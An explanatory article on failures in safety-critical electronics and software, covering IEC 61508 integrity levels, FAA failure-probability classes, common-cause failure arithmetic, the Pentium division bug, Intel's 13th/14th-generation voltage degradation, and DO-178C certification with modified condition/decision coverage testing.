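# Failures in safety-critical chips and software: how they differ from faults in personal devices, how they are tested for, and what they cost

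## What makes a chip or program safety-critical

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people. Examples include the computers that move an airliner's control surfaces and the electronics that shut down a nuclear reactor or work a car's brakes. These systems use the same general kinds of processors, memory and software as a phone or laptop, and they fail in many of the same ways. But their failures can do more harm, and engineers and regulators tolerate fewer of them.

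### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in hardware, software or a specification, and it may go unnoticed for years. A failure occurs when a system stops doing what its users require. For example, a program has a fault from the day a programmer writes a wrong line of code, but it fails later, when an unusual input makes the processor run that line.

Computer scientists usually put a third term, error, between fault and failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the source of the standard vocabulary, and the Hasso Plattner Institute's *Dependable Systems Course* (2014) has a short version. A fault, once active, puts part of the system into a wrong state, called an error. If the error spreads far enough to alter the service the system delivers, the system has failed. That failure can in turn be a fault in a larger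 system. When a power supply fails, for example, the computer that depends on it has acquired a fault. Designers can interrupt this sequence at any step. Memory that corrects a flipped bit, for instance, removes the error before it causes a failure.

Aviation uses the word "error" differently. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the systems of large aircraft, defines an error as a person's mistake, such as a mechanic's slip or a wrong requirement. It also counts a part as failed whether it stops working or keeps running but works wrongly. The second kind of failure can be more dangerous, because a pilot who sees a blank display at least knows to look elsewhere.

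### Random and systematic causes

The usual division of failures by cause comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems (*Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2010). A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because part of the hardware has degraded. For example, the insulation in one memory cell might wear through after nine years while millions of neighbouring cells keep working. Nobody could have predicted which cell would fail or when, but a manufacturer with enough chips in service can estimate how many will fail in a year.

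A systematic fault is a mistake in design, code or requirements. Every copy has it, and the same conditions trigger it every time. The chipmaker Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* gives the example of a designer who chooses a 3-volt capacitor where the circuit needs a 5-volt one. Every board then has the weakness, and a technician who replaces a burnt capacitor with an identical one puts the fault back. Other systematic faults cause failures only when something triggers them. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, the trigger may be a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition or a bad sensor reading. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic.

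The line between systematic and random failures is less clear than the definitions suggest. A systematic fault can look random to a repair shop because the capacitors it affects burn out on different days. Cosmic radiation, in contrast, causes random failures that may not fit the definition of random. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Morgan (2018) called the IEC's definition of random failure incomplete and gave the example of stray photons that strike a bit in memory. Such a strike can leave the chip undamaged, so it is odd to describe it as degradation. Engineers use the term single event upset when one energetic particle changes a stored bit without lasting damage. It makes most sense to treat these upsets as random, because only a probability can describe when one will happen.

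### The same part in two places

Whether a chip is safety-critical depends on how it is used. The same type of memory chip might store photographs in a phone or the angle of a control surface in a flight computer. The FAA accordingly describes a safety-critical function as one whose failure would be catastrophic at a time when the aircraft needs it.

Whether a chip is safety-critical depends on how it is used. On an airliner, the FAA sets no limit on the probability of losing the seat-back films. The manufacturer has to show only that the entertainment system cannot harm anything else, for instance by starting a fire or exposing passengers to high voltage. If the same memory chip were used in the flight computer, the manufacturer would have to work out what its failure could do to the aircraft and keep the probability of that outcome below a limit. The same reasoning can apply to a personal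 device, such as a phone being used to call an ambulance.

Severity therefore defines the class, but other differences tend to come with it. A phone's owner can recover from a failure by restarting the phone and losing a minute, whereas a pilot near the ground may have only seconds, and the FAA asks manufacturers to verify that a crew will recognise a failure and can realistically respond in time. People replace phones after a few years, while aircraft and power plants run for decades, so parts have more time to wear out and rare inputs have more time to occur. Repairs also take longer. A phone maker can send out a fix overnight, but anyone who modifies a certified aircraft must at least reassess its safety analysis, and the aircraft may earn no revenue while technicians install the change.

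Consumer products sell in far larger numbers than airliners, so a systematic fault in a popular processor reaches many more people. But safety systems often run several identical copies side by side in one machine and depend on them not failing together. Who bears the loss also differs. The owner of a broken laptop chose it and may have a warranty, whereas passengers and a power plant's neighbours had no say in which processor the designers picked. Airlines that made no mistake can also end up paying for a grounded fleet.

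These differences make it plausible that reliability matters more in safety-critical systems than in personal devices, but they do not prove that it does by every measure. A small financial loss for each of a hundred million device owners could well add up to more than the cost of grounding an aircraft fleet. The comparison depends on the case and on whether one counts injuries, money or trust.

### Target failure rates

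Engineers measure the rate of random hardware failures in FIT, or failures per billion device-hours. For a device that never switches off, one FIT is one failure in about 114,000 years. The rate describes a population and does not predict how long one device will last. Among 10,000 chips rated at 100 FIT each, about one will fail every 1,000 hours.

*Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, a June 2026 report that Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reproduces failure rates from a database that pools more than 50 published sources. The processor module of a programmable logic controller, the rugged small computer that runs factory and plant equipment, has a rate of 600 to 2,500 FIT (failures per billion hours). Portable computers have a rate of 20,000 to 90,000 FIT, or one failure in roughly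 one to six years of continuous running. The categories still include mainframes and minicomputers, so the data are not recent, and the gap between the two rates matters more than the exact values.

For large aircraft the FAA ties the permitted probability of a failure to its worst effect.

| Class of failure | Effect on people aboard, other than the flight crew | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
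|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

The last row corresponds to 1 FIT for a whole function, such as control of the elevators. This figure dates from the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was certifying Concorde. The authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so it set a limit of one per 10 million hours for all systems together. Checking the sum of every hazard proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic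 system failures and divided the limit equally among them, allowing each a rate of one per billion flight hours.

These values should not be read as more precise than intended. The FAA says they are not accident-rate goals and restricts them to hazards that can be controlled statistically. A separate rule forbids any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, so a manufacturer cannot justify such a design by showing that the failure is unlikely. Nobody can run a test long enough to demonstrate one failure in a billion hours, so certification has to work around that limit.

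IEC 61508 sets its targets by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Some safety functions, such as a reactor's protection system, act only when something else has gone wrong. Their target is a probability of failure on demand, or the chance that the system does not act when needed. Functions that work frequently or all the time have a target failure rate per hour instead. The table below gives the ranges as reproduced by the NRC, with the equivalent in FIT added in the last column.

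| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | In FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 |

IEC sets no failure target below the lower edge of SIL 4, which is 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a single safety system, however many channels it has, because it considers these values to be what designers can currently achieve with relatively complex electronics. Voting on a third edition of the standard closed on 13 November 2026. The 2025 draft of that edition kept both the per-demand and per-hour targets.

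For random failures, a target of this kind is fairly easy to interpret, because a manufacturer can add up the failure rates of the parts and compare the total with the target. For systematic failures, IEC concedes that nobody can generally quantify the probability, but it lets a manufacturer claim the target for a function if the work has met all the standard's requirements. The number then reflects confidence in the process. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, explains that manufacturers deal with systematic failures through rigorous development and leave them out of a chip's calculated metrics. A chip's FIT figure therefore doesn't cover design bugs.

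Specialists disagree about whether to estimate the probability that a systematic fault will cause a failure. The NRC takes its account of the dispute from a 2024 white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a power-industry research body. Engineers mostly hold that a systematic fault always causes a failure once its trigger occurs, and that generic statistics are inappropriate because each fault belongs to a particular design. Analysts who build risk models of whole plants estimate the likelihood anyway, from data, models or expert judgement. The engineers seem right that such estimates are weak, but leaving software out of a risk model in effect sets its failure probability to zero, which everyone knows is wrong.

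### Four channels and one shared fault

A controller module rated at 1,500 FIT fails more than a thousand times too often to perform a function limited to 1 FIT on its own. Designers therefore use redundancy: several channels do the same job, so that one can fail without endangering anyone. If two such modules failed independently, both would fail within the same hour about twice in a trillion hours. The benefit of redundancy depends almost entirely on that independence.

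Take a reactor protection system with four channels. Each has its own sensors and processor, and each votes for a reactor trip, a rapid shutdown, when it detects a dangerous condition. Any two votes trip the reactor. The plant can thus lose two channels and still shut down, and one channel's false alarm does not stop it. Suppose that each channel fails on demand with probability 0.001. The system then fails only if three or four channels fail at once, and there are four ways to choose three channels out of four. With independent failures the probability is

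4 × 0.001³ × 0.999 + 0.001⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹

or about 4 failures in a billion demands.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures come from something that disables all four. Engineers call the failure of several redundant channels from one shared cause a common-cause failure. The NRC describes the usual way to calculate it, the beta-factor model, which assumes that a constant fraction of each channel's failure probability (beta, here 0.05) comes from events that disable the whole group. The shared part is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The independent part, 4 × 0.00095³, is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which is negligible in comparison. The system fails about 5 times in 100,000 demands, roughly 12,500 times as often as before.

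| Shared fraction of channel failures | System failures on demand | Compared with independent channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 in a billion | 1 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 2,500 times |
| 5% | 5 in 100,000 | 12,500 times |
| 20% | 20 in 100,000 | 50,000 times |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 250,000 times |

Adding more identical channels does not help. A fifth, under the same two-vote rule, lowers the probability of failure from independent faults to about 4 in a trillion, but the total stays at 5 in 100,000. A backup that works on a different principle and fails as often as once in 100 demands would cut the total a hundredfold if it shared no cause of failure with the four channels.

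The 5% figure matches some published values but is well below others. The NRC cites a Norwegian offshore handbook that gives 0.05 for programmable safety systems, 0.07 for standard industrial controllers and 0.03 for hardwired logic. EPRI proposes 0.05 for digital components in general, provided the plant has first justified how it handles systematic errors. An Idaho National Laboratory case study of a reactor trip system used about 0.17 and 0.21 for two kinds of processor. None of these values rests on much field evidence from digital systems in nuclear plants, where usable common-cause data are scarce. In a study of the electronics that start a reactor's emergency water injection, raising the assumed fraction from 0.01 to 0.2 increased the calculated unavailability nearly in proportion, from 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.2 × 10⁻⁵.

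Identical software pushes the fraction towards its maximum. Four copies of a circuit board age a little differently, and one may have a bad solder joint that the others lack. But if a program mishandles some combination of inputs, all four channels running it will mishandle that combination when they receive it. The NRC notes that analysts therefore often give identical redundant software modules a beta of 1.0. Suppose that, in the example, software accounts for a tenth of each channel's failures, with a beta of 1.0, and hardware for the rest, with a beta of 0.05. The system would then fail about 14.5 times in 100,000 demands, and software would cause more than two thirds of those failures. On this arithmetic alone, the system drops from the SIL 4 range to SIL 3.

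The FAA similarly treats multiple failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. Four channels with the same bug may therefore count as one failure, subject to the rule against catastrophic single failures. The FAA's list of possible common causes also includes some that don't involve code, such as power loss, fluid leaks, fire and a sensor that supplies several systems.

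The usual defence is diversity. Engineers build the channels differently, using different processors, different programs or a separate hardwired circuit, so that one mistake does not disable them all. This protection has limits, because two teams that faithfully follow the same wrong requirement can write different programs with the same fault. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures* lists errors in the requirements among the main sources of systematic software faults. Analysts lower beta when the modules differ in their inputs or functions, but it is hard to say by how much they should lower it, since the NRC finds too little data to fix a value.

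## Faults in personal computers: the Pentium of 1994 and Intel's desktop chips of 2024

Intel has had two well-known faults in processors for personal computers, thirty years apart. The Pentium, released in 1993, occasionally gave a wrong answer when it divided. Some desktop chips of the 13th and 14th Core generations, on sale from 2022, wore out early because they ran at too high a voltage. Owners lost money and time, and the main remedy both times was a replacement chip. The two faults are therefore a useful baseline for comparison with chip faults in aircraft and reactors, where replacement is much harder.

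### How the Pentium divided

In long division the hard part is choosing each digit of the answer. Intel's previous processor, the 486, divided in binary and produced one bit of the answer per clock cycle. The Pentium used a method called SRT, named after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. It worked in base 4, so it produced two bits at a time.

SRT tolerates a slightly wrong digit because later digits can be negative. Take 45,789 divided by 1,535. An estimate from the leading digits gives 3 as the first digit, which is one too many and leaves a remainder of −27. Ordinary long division would require changing the 3 to a 2. SRT keeps the 3, brings down the 9 to give −261, and uses −1 as the next digit. The result is 3 × 10 − 1, or 29, the correct whole-number answer.

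In base 4 the permitted digits are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. At each step the processor has a remainder p and a divisor d, chooses a digit q, and calculates

next p = 4 × (p − q × d)

The method works as long as p stays between −8/3 and 8/3 (about 2.67) times d. If p is 2.5d, choosing the digit 2 leaves 0.5d, and multiplying by 4 gives 2d, which is within the limit. Choosing 0 leaves 2.5d, which becomes 10d, and no later digit can bring the remainder back within the limit.

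The Pentium chose each digit of the quotient from a lookup table of 2,048 cells, using seven bits of the remainder and four of the divisor. Intel's engineers filled the cells beyond the remainder's limit with 0, since no remainder should reach them. Five cells just inside the limit also contained 0 instead of 2.

Intel blamed a script that left out a few entries when it loaded the table into the chip's design. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which reconstructs the table from the transistors visible under a microscope, counts 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, and instead traces them to a mathematical mistake. To save time, the Pentium added up only the leading bits of the remainder before consulting the table, so the lookup could land one cell too low. Intel had to lower some of the table's boundaries to allow for this, but it also lowered the top one, which should have stayed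 where it was. This explanation seems better because the missing entries lie along the misplaced boundary, a pattern we would not expect from a copying error.

Only about one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, even though five of the 2,048 cells are bad, because the remainder has to take an unlikely path to reach a bad cell. The divisor must also start with one of five bit patterns and continue with a run of ones. Edelman (1997) gave a new proof that the run must include six particular bits. Most such divisors lie just below 3, 9, 15, 21 or 27, or one of those numbers multiplied or divided by a power of two.

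The best-known example is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. The correct answer starts 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. In a December 1994 trade analysis, *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, Gwennap suggested that owners test their machines by doing the division in a spreadsheet and multiplying the result by 3,145,727. A sound processor returned 4,195,835, while a faulty one returned 4,195,579 without any warning.

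### Once in 27,000 years or once in 24 days

Intel found the fault through testing in the spring or early summer of 1994 and corrected it in later chips without telling customers. In October Professor Nicely, a number theorist, noticed wrong results in calculations with prime numbers and traced them to the Pentium. Intel then estimated that an average spreadsheet user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years. In December IBM Research (1994) estimated once every 24 days.

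Both companies divided the odds of an error by the number of divisions a user makes in a day. The third row of the table below is Gwennap's estimate for engineers who run heavy simulations.

| Estimate | Chance of error per division | Divisions per day | Time between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, spreadsheet user | 1 in 9 billion | 1,000 | 9 million days |
| IBM, spreadsheet user | 1 in 100 million | 4.2 million | 24 days |
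| Gwennap, engineering user | 1 in 9 billion | 100 million | About 3 months |

(Nine million days is nearer 25,000 years than 27,000, but the difference hardly matters here.)

The two companies' results differ by a factor of about 378,000, mostly because they disagreed about how people use spreadsheets. Their figures differ by a factor of 4,200 for the number of divisions and 90 for the chance of error.

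Intel estimated the chance of error by assuming that every pattern of bits was equally likely. IBM objected that people work with prices and percentages. For example, 4.1 − 1.1 should be 3, but a computer's rounding can make the result slightly less than 3, where there are divisors that can trigger the error. IBM's experiments with short decimal numbers produced such a divisor once in every 250 to 3,000 calculations. IBM assumed a rate of one in 1,000 and estimated that one numerator in 100,000 would trigger the error with such a divisor, which gives a chance of error of one in 100 million per division. In IBM's worked example, a contractor's yearly income came out as $43,690.53 instead of $43,690.67.

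IBM estimated the number of divisions by assuming that a spreadsheet recalculates for 15 minutes a day at about 4,700 divisions a second. Gwennap thought this absurd. Most recalculations repeat the same divisions on the same numbers, and a division that was correct the first time will be correct again. To reach IBM's figure, a spreadsheet would have to divide millions of different numbers a day. IBM also sold a competing processor, and Gwennap regarded IBM's suspension of Pentium sales as a marketing ploy.

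Intel was probably closer to the truth for ordinary users. In a statement reproduced by the software company MathWorks, Intel said the mathematician was the only user it knew the flaw had affected. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an error that gives no warning would mostly go unreported. Better evidence comes from the makers of the mathematics program Mathematica, who reported in *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018) that their large collection of routine tests had never hit the error by chance.

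But an average is a poor guide to any particular user's error rate. Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application* reports a study by the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, who found rates from one in 40 billion for perfectly random numbers to one in a few thousand for the most vulnerable applications. That last rate is far higher than IBM's one in 100 million, which Gwennap had called an extreme upper bound.

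The dispute also shows why engineers are reluctant to give a systematic fault a failure rate. For the same chip, Intel's estimate works out at about 4 wrong answers per billion hours and IBM's at about 1.7 million, only because the two companies assumed different inputs. If every wrong answer counted as a dangerous failure, Intel's rate would fall within the range for SIL 4, the strictest level in IEC 61508. IBM's would be more than 170 times the limit for the least strict level.

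### How a small error cost $475 million

At first Intel replaced chips only for customers who persuaded it that they needed the accuracy. Owners complained online, CNN reported the fault on 22 November, and newspapers and talk shows covered it. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. About a week later Intel agreed to replace the chip for any owner who asked, at a cost of $475 million.

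Gwennap had expected the restricted programme to cost less than $10 million. The final bill was nearly fifty times that forecast, for a flaw that few customers would ever have met. A recall of all 4 to 5 million faulty chips, at about $250 each, would have cost more than $1 billion. Intel's refusal to replace chips unconditionally, which left owners to prove that they deserved a working product, seems to have done more damage than the arithmetic error. It also did not help that the fault was easy to reproduce. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, suggested that Intel could hardly tell people they would never see an error that they could produce at will on their own computers.

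Ordinary testing could have found the fault, though not easily before the chip existed. A tester needs about 6 billion random divisions for an even chance of hitting it. These would take about 40 minutes at the peak speed Gwennap gives for a 100 MHz Pentium, but far longer in a software simulation of an unfinished chip. Hand-picked tests were also unlikely to find the fault, since an engineer who believes that a cell is unreachable has no reason to write a test for it. Testing every case is impossible, because there are about 2 × 10³¹ pairs of the 52-bit fractions in standard double-precision numbers, and a machine checking a billion pairs a second would need more than 600 trillion years.

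In the following years, Intel took up formal verification, in which engineers use a computer to prove that a design gives the right result for every possible input. By 2008, when the first Core i7 chips came out, these proofs were its main check on the part of the processor that does arithmetic. Intel also made its chips easier to correct after sale. The Pentium's microcode, the low-level program that controls the processor's circuits, could not be changed after manufacture. From the Pentium Pro of 1995 onwards, a computer could load small corrections to the microcode each time it started.

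### Chips that aged too fast

A proof that a circuit's logic is correct does not cover how its transistors will age. Every processor has a minimum operating voltage, below which its circuits switch too slowly for its clock speed. In some of Intel's 13th and 14th generation chips, this minimum gradually rose above the voltage supplied, causing programs to crash or the whole computer to freeze.

In Intel's statement of September 2024, *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, Hannaford traced the problem to a clock tree circuit, part of the wiring that distributes the timing signal inside each core. High voltage and temperature aged this circuit and changed the proportion of each clock cycle for which the signal is high. At 6 billion cycles a second, a cycle lasts about 0.17 nanoseconds, so even a small change can leave other circuits too little time to finish. Intel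 listed four causes.

| What exposed the chip to stress | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Motherboard settings that exceeded Intel's power guidance | Intel's default settings |
| Microcode that let i9 chips run at higher performance levels even when hot | Update 0x125, June 2024 |
| Microcode that requested high voltages too often and for too long | Update 0x129, August 2024 |
| Microcode and motherboard software that requested high voltages at idle or under light load | Update 0x12B, September 2024 |

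An owner who installed the August update promptly could still have had a chip that was ageing too fast while the computer sat idle.

None of these updates could repair a damaged chip. Microcode controls the voltage that the processor requests from the motherboard, and the August update slowed future ageing by limiting requests to 1.55 volts. Intel described it as preventive, for processors that did not yet have symptoms, and said that the effects of high voltage accumulate. Running a worn chip more slowly may keep it usable for a while. Raising its voltage might also make it more stable, but high voltage caused the wear.

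The microcode mistake, like the 3-volt capacitor in the earlier example, was a systematic fault that looked like random wear, because chips failed at different times depending on their workload, temperature and settings. A manufacturer that treated each returned chip as an isolated hardware failure could easily miss the shared cause.

Owners also had trouble identifying the fault. In a comment under Hannaford's statement, one owner reported weeks of crashes on a chip that had passed Intel's diagnostic tool. Another program, which tested each core separately, found a calculation error on one core within 11 seconds. This is a single unverified account, but a general check could plausibly miss a weakness in two of 24 cores. Such a chip can also corrupt data without crashing, as some defective server chips do.

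### Warranties, lawsuits and later updates

Intel extended the chips' warranty from three years to five, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Negyedik Core i9-14900K processzorát fogyasztja* (2026). The company declined to recall the chips, and Digital Trends reported that it had not committed to refunds. For replacements, Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* directs those who bought a boxed processor to Intel and everyone else to the maker of their computer.

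That split is central to the lawsuit that buyers filed in Delaware on 15 November 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Intel Sued Over Processors That Allegedly Freeze, Crash*, 2024). In their *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that Intel has not agreed to replace damaged chips directly for people who bought ready-built computers, whose own warranties may have run out. They also allege that Intel had known of stability problems since late 2022 but did not disclose the defect until July 2024. They say the September update slows the chips down, so even owners of undamaged processors have lost performance they paid for. Intel's tests found no slowdown beyond the normal variation between runs.

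Intel followed the September update with another, 0x12F, after investigating a limited number of reports about computers that had run for days under light load. It said the root cause had not changed. In October 2026, Windows Forum's *Core i9-14900K Instability Report* repeated Intel's advice to install that version or a newer one, after a report that one owner was having trouble with a fourth processor. That owner's case is unverified, and faulty memory or a bad motherboard could cause similar crashes.

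The voltage fault's cost to Intel is hard to estimate. Stempel (2025) reports that Intel's shares fell 26% in one day in August 2024, wiping out $32 billion of market value, but the fall followed a quarterly loss and an announcement of mass layoffs, so it should not be attributed to the fault. The cost of lost trust is hard to isolate for Boeing as well.

### The case that consumer reliability matters as much

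These two faults give some support to the view that reliability matters as much in personal devices as in aircraft or reactors, mainly because of their scale. Tom's Hardware's *Intel class action lawsuit investigation begins* notes that the voltage problem extended to mainstream processors, which Intel sells by the tens of millions. Most of those chips may never fail, but if even a small fraction did, many people would be affected. Several plaintiffs in Delaware say they spent dozens of hours looking for the cause of their crashes. If 100,000 owners lost 24 hours each, the total would be 2.4 million hours, or about 1,200 years of full-time work.

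The number of devices in use matters for injuries too, because people now depend on personal devices in emergencies. A phone may be the only way to call an ambulance, and some people with diabetes rely on a phone app to wake them when their blood sugar is dangerously low. As an invented example, suppose that a billion phones each crash once a month, and that one crash in 100 million blocks a call or an alarm that would have saved a life. That would mean 120 deaths a year, about as many as in the loss of an airliner, even though the risk per crash is tiny. Nobody investigates such deaths as a group, so they would be easy to overlook.

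Many engineers also run structural and circuit simulations on ordinary desktop machines, so a fault in a consumer chip can lead to errors in the design of a bridge or an aircraft. Gwennap warned that the Pentium's error could, in the worst case, lead to an incorrectly designed part. Losing customers' trust can be expensive even when nobody is hurt, as Intel found in 1994.

This argument seems right about money, since a consumer fault can easily cost more than many industrial ones. The evidence on trust is mixed. Robert Colwell, who led the design of the Pentium Pro, thought the 1994 affair might have helped Intel by making the Pentium famous and showing that the company would stand behind it. The argument is weaker on injuries, at least for any single device. A phone crash kills only if it happens during an emergency and no other phone is within reach, whereas people's lives depend on a flight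 computer throughout every flight. All the phones in the world together could well pose a greater risk than all the airliners, which would be a reason for stricter standards for emergency calls and medical alarms, though not for a phone's games.

### What a computer's owner can do

The simplest option for the owner of a faulty PC is to switch it off. This may lose an afternoon's work, but the machine is safe once it stops. An aircraft in flight has no such safe state. A reactor can shut down, but its fuel keeps producing heat that the plant must remove.

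Pentium owners could also repeat a doubtful calculation on an older computer. Software makers worked around the fault by having their programs check each divisor and, if it could trigger an error, scale both numbers by the same fraction, which leaves the quotient unchanged. Gwennap put the loss of speed at under 5%. Owners of the later chips could install new microcode the day it appeared, turn off the damaged cores or put their previous processor back in. They could also buy another chip without anyone's permission. Roach (2026), in *Intel's flagship Core i9-14900K drops to all-time low price of $359.99*, reported that the Core i9-14900K, the top model in the affected range, was on sale for that price by late November 2026. One of the Delaware plaintiffs had paid $519.99 for the same model in March 2024.

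Some owners cannot use these remedies. The plaintiffs argue that the average consumer cannot replace a processor, and a school with a room full of affected computers cannot simply switch to a spare. But the school can switch to another company's processors without the safety analysis that the same change would require in a certified aircraft.

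## How flight software and electronics are certified, and what testing cannot show

Regulators cannot measure whether flight software fails less than once in a billion hours, so they judge how engineers specified, wrote and checked it. DO-178C describes the work regulators expect for software, and DO-254 describes it for electronics.

RTCA, a US standards organisation for aviation, published the first version of DO-178 in 1982 and the current version, DO-178C, in December 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts DO-178C as one way, but not the only way, to satisfy the airworthiness rules for software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives closely matching guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

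### From a hazard to a design assurance level

Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of an airliner's wings after landing. They destroy much of the wings' lift, so the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip. When software raises them automatically, safety engineers first list the ways this function could go wrong and judge the worst effect of each. If the spoilers stay down after a landing on a long, dry runway, the crew can probably brake harder and stop in time. But if they rise while the aircraft is still 30 metres up, it could drop onto the ground and kill people. That outcome is catastrophic, so it sets the class of the whole function.

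The class then sets the design assurance level, a grade from A to E that determines how strictly engineers must develop the software. *DesCert* (2022) matches the levels to the classes of failure, and *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) counts the objectives at each level. The last column of the table below comes from NASA's *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues. They wrote it for DO-178B, but its successor, DO-178C, kept these rules.

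| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, every outcome of each decision, and the separate effect of each condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No rule |
| E | No safety effect | None | No rule |

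The biggest step is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, a developer has to show that the finished program meets its main requirements, but doesn't have to show much about its detailed design or source code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but it requires independent checks of more items.

### Requirements, reviews and records

DO-178C divides development into four steps, according to *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014). Engineers turn the system's requirements into high-level software requirements, then into a detailed design with low-level requirements, then into source code. Finally, they load the compiled program into the aircraft's computer. For the spoilers, the chain might look like this.

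| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | Raise the spoilers automatically after landing, and never in flight |
| High-level requirement | Raise the spoilers if the pilot has armed them and the aircraft is on the ground |
| Low-level requirement | Treat the aircraft as on the ground if the landing gear carries weight or the wheels are spinning |
| Source code | raise = armed and (weight or spinning) |

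Each stage must be traceable to the one above. A reviewer should be able to trace any line of code back to the requirement it implements, and any requirement forward to its code and tests. Designers also add their own requirements. For example, they might have the software ignore any wheel-speed signal that lasts less than a tenth of a second, to filter out noise. This rule doesn't come from the system requirement, so the developer has to pass it to the safety engineers, who check that the delay creates no new hazard.

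Some checks need independence, meaning that someone other than an item's author verifies it. In *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out the reasoning implied by DO-178C at each level. They found that at Levels A and B, someone independent must confirm, for example, that the source code complies with the low-level requirements and that the algorithms are accurate.

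Configuration control links all this evidence to the version of the program it describes. If engineers change a line after testing, the old test results apply only to the earlier version. Developers therefore label every version, record every problem and change, and archive their tools as well as the code, because a different version of a compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) might produce slightly different instructions. As an example of the paperwork involved, *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) tracks seven objectives just for checking the software requirements.

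DO-254 applies similar discipline to electronics. RTCA published it in 2000, and the FAA recognised it in 2005. It covers circuit boards, whole replaceable units and custom chips, including chips that engineers configure after manufacture. Engineers describe a custom chip's logic in text much like a program, so it can contain the same kinds of mistake. A commercial processor is harder to check because its buyer usually can't inspect the design, and the buyer may inherit errors like those in the Pentium's lookup table. Radiation can also disrupt a chip whose logic is correct, a problem that led to the Airbus A320 recall of 2025.

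### Testing a decision with three conditions

Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. This measurement can reveal code that no requirement calls for, or requirements that need more thorough tests.

The line of code for the spoilers is a decision with three conditions: the pilot has armed the spoilers, the landing gear is carrying weight, and the wheels are spinning. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. A decision with *n* conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests, and four are enough for this one.

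| Test | Armed | Weight on landing gear | Wheels spinning | Spoilers should rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot armed the spoilers, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the effect of weight on the landing gear, and tests 3 and 4 that of the spinning wheels.

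Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy Level B, since they produce one "yes" and one "no". Test 3 catches a mistake that they would miss. If the programmer had forgotten the rest of the line and written only "raise = armed", tests 1 and 2 would still pass, but in flight the spoilers would rise as soon as the pilot armed them.

Testing all eight combinations would be easy here, but the number doubles with each added condition. Hayhurst and colleagues give data from five pieces of airliner equipment, in which two decisions had between 36 and 76 conditions. Thirty-six independent inputs have about 69 billion combinations, and testing them all at 100 per second would take 22 years. For the same decision, 37 tests could satisfy MC/DC.

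### What full coverage misses

Tests that satisfy MC/DC can miss a simple coding mistake. Suppose the programmer wrote "either weight or spinning, but not both". All four tests would pass, and a coverage tool would report 100%. On an ordinary landing, however, the gear carries weight and the wheels spin, so the spoilers would stay down. Of the 256 possible rules for three yes-or-no inputs, 16 pass these four tests, but only one is right. A tester working from the requirements would almost certainly include an ordinary landing. This is why Hayhurst and colleagues insist that coverage is a way to measure tests, not to design them.

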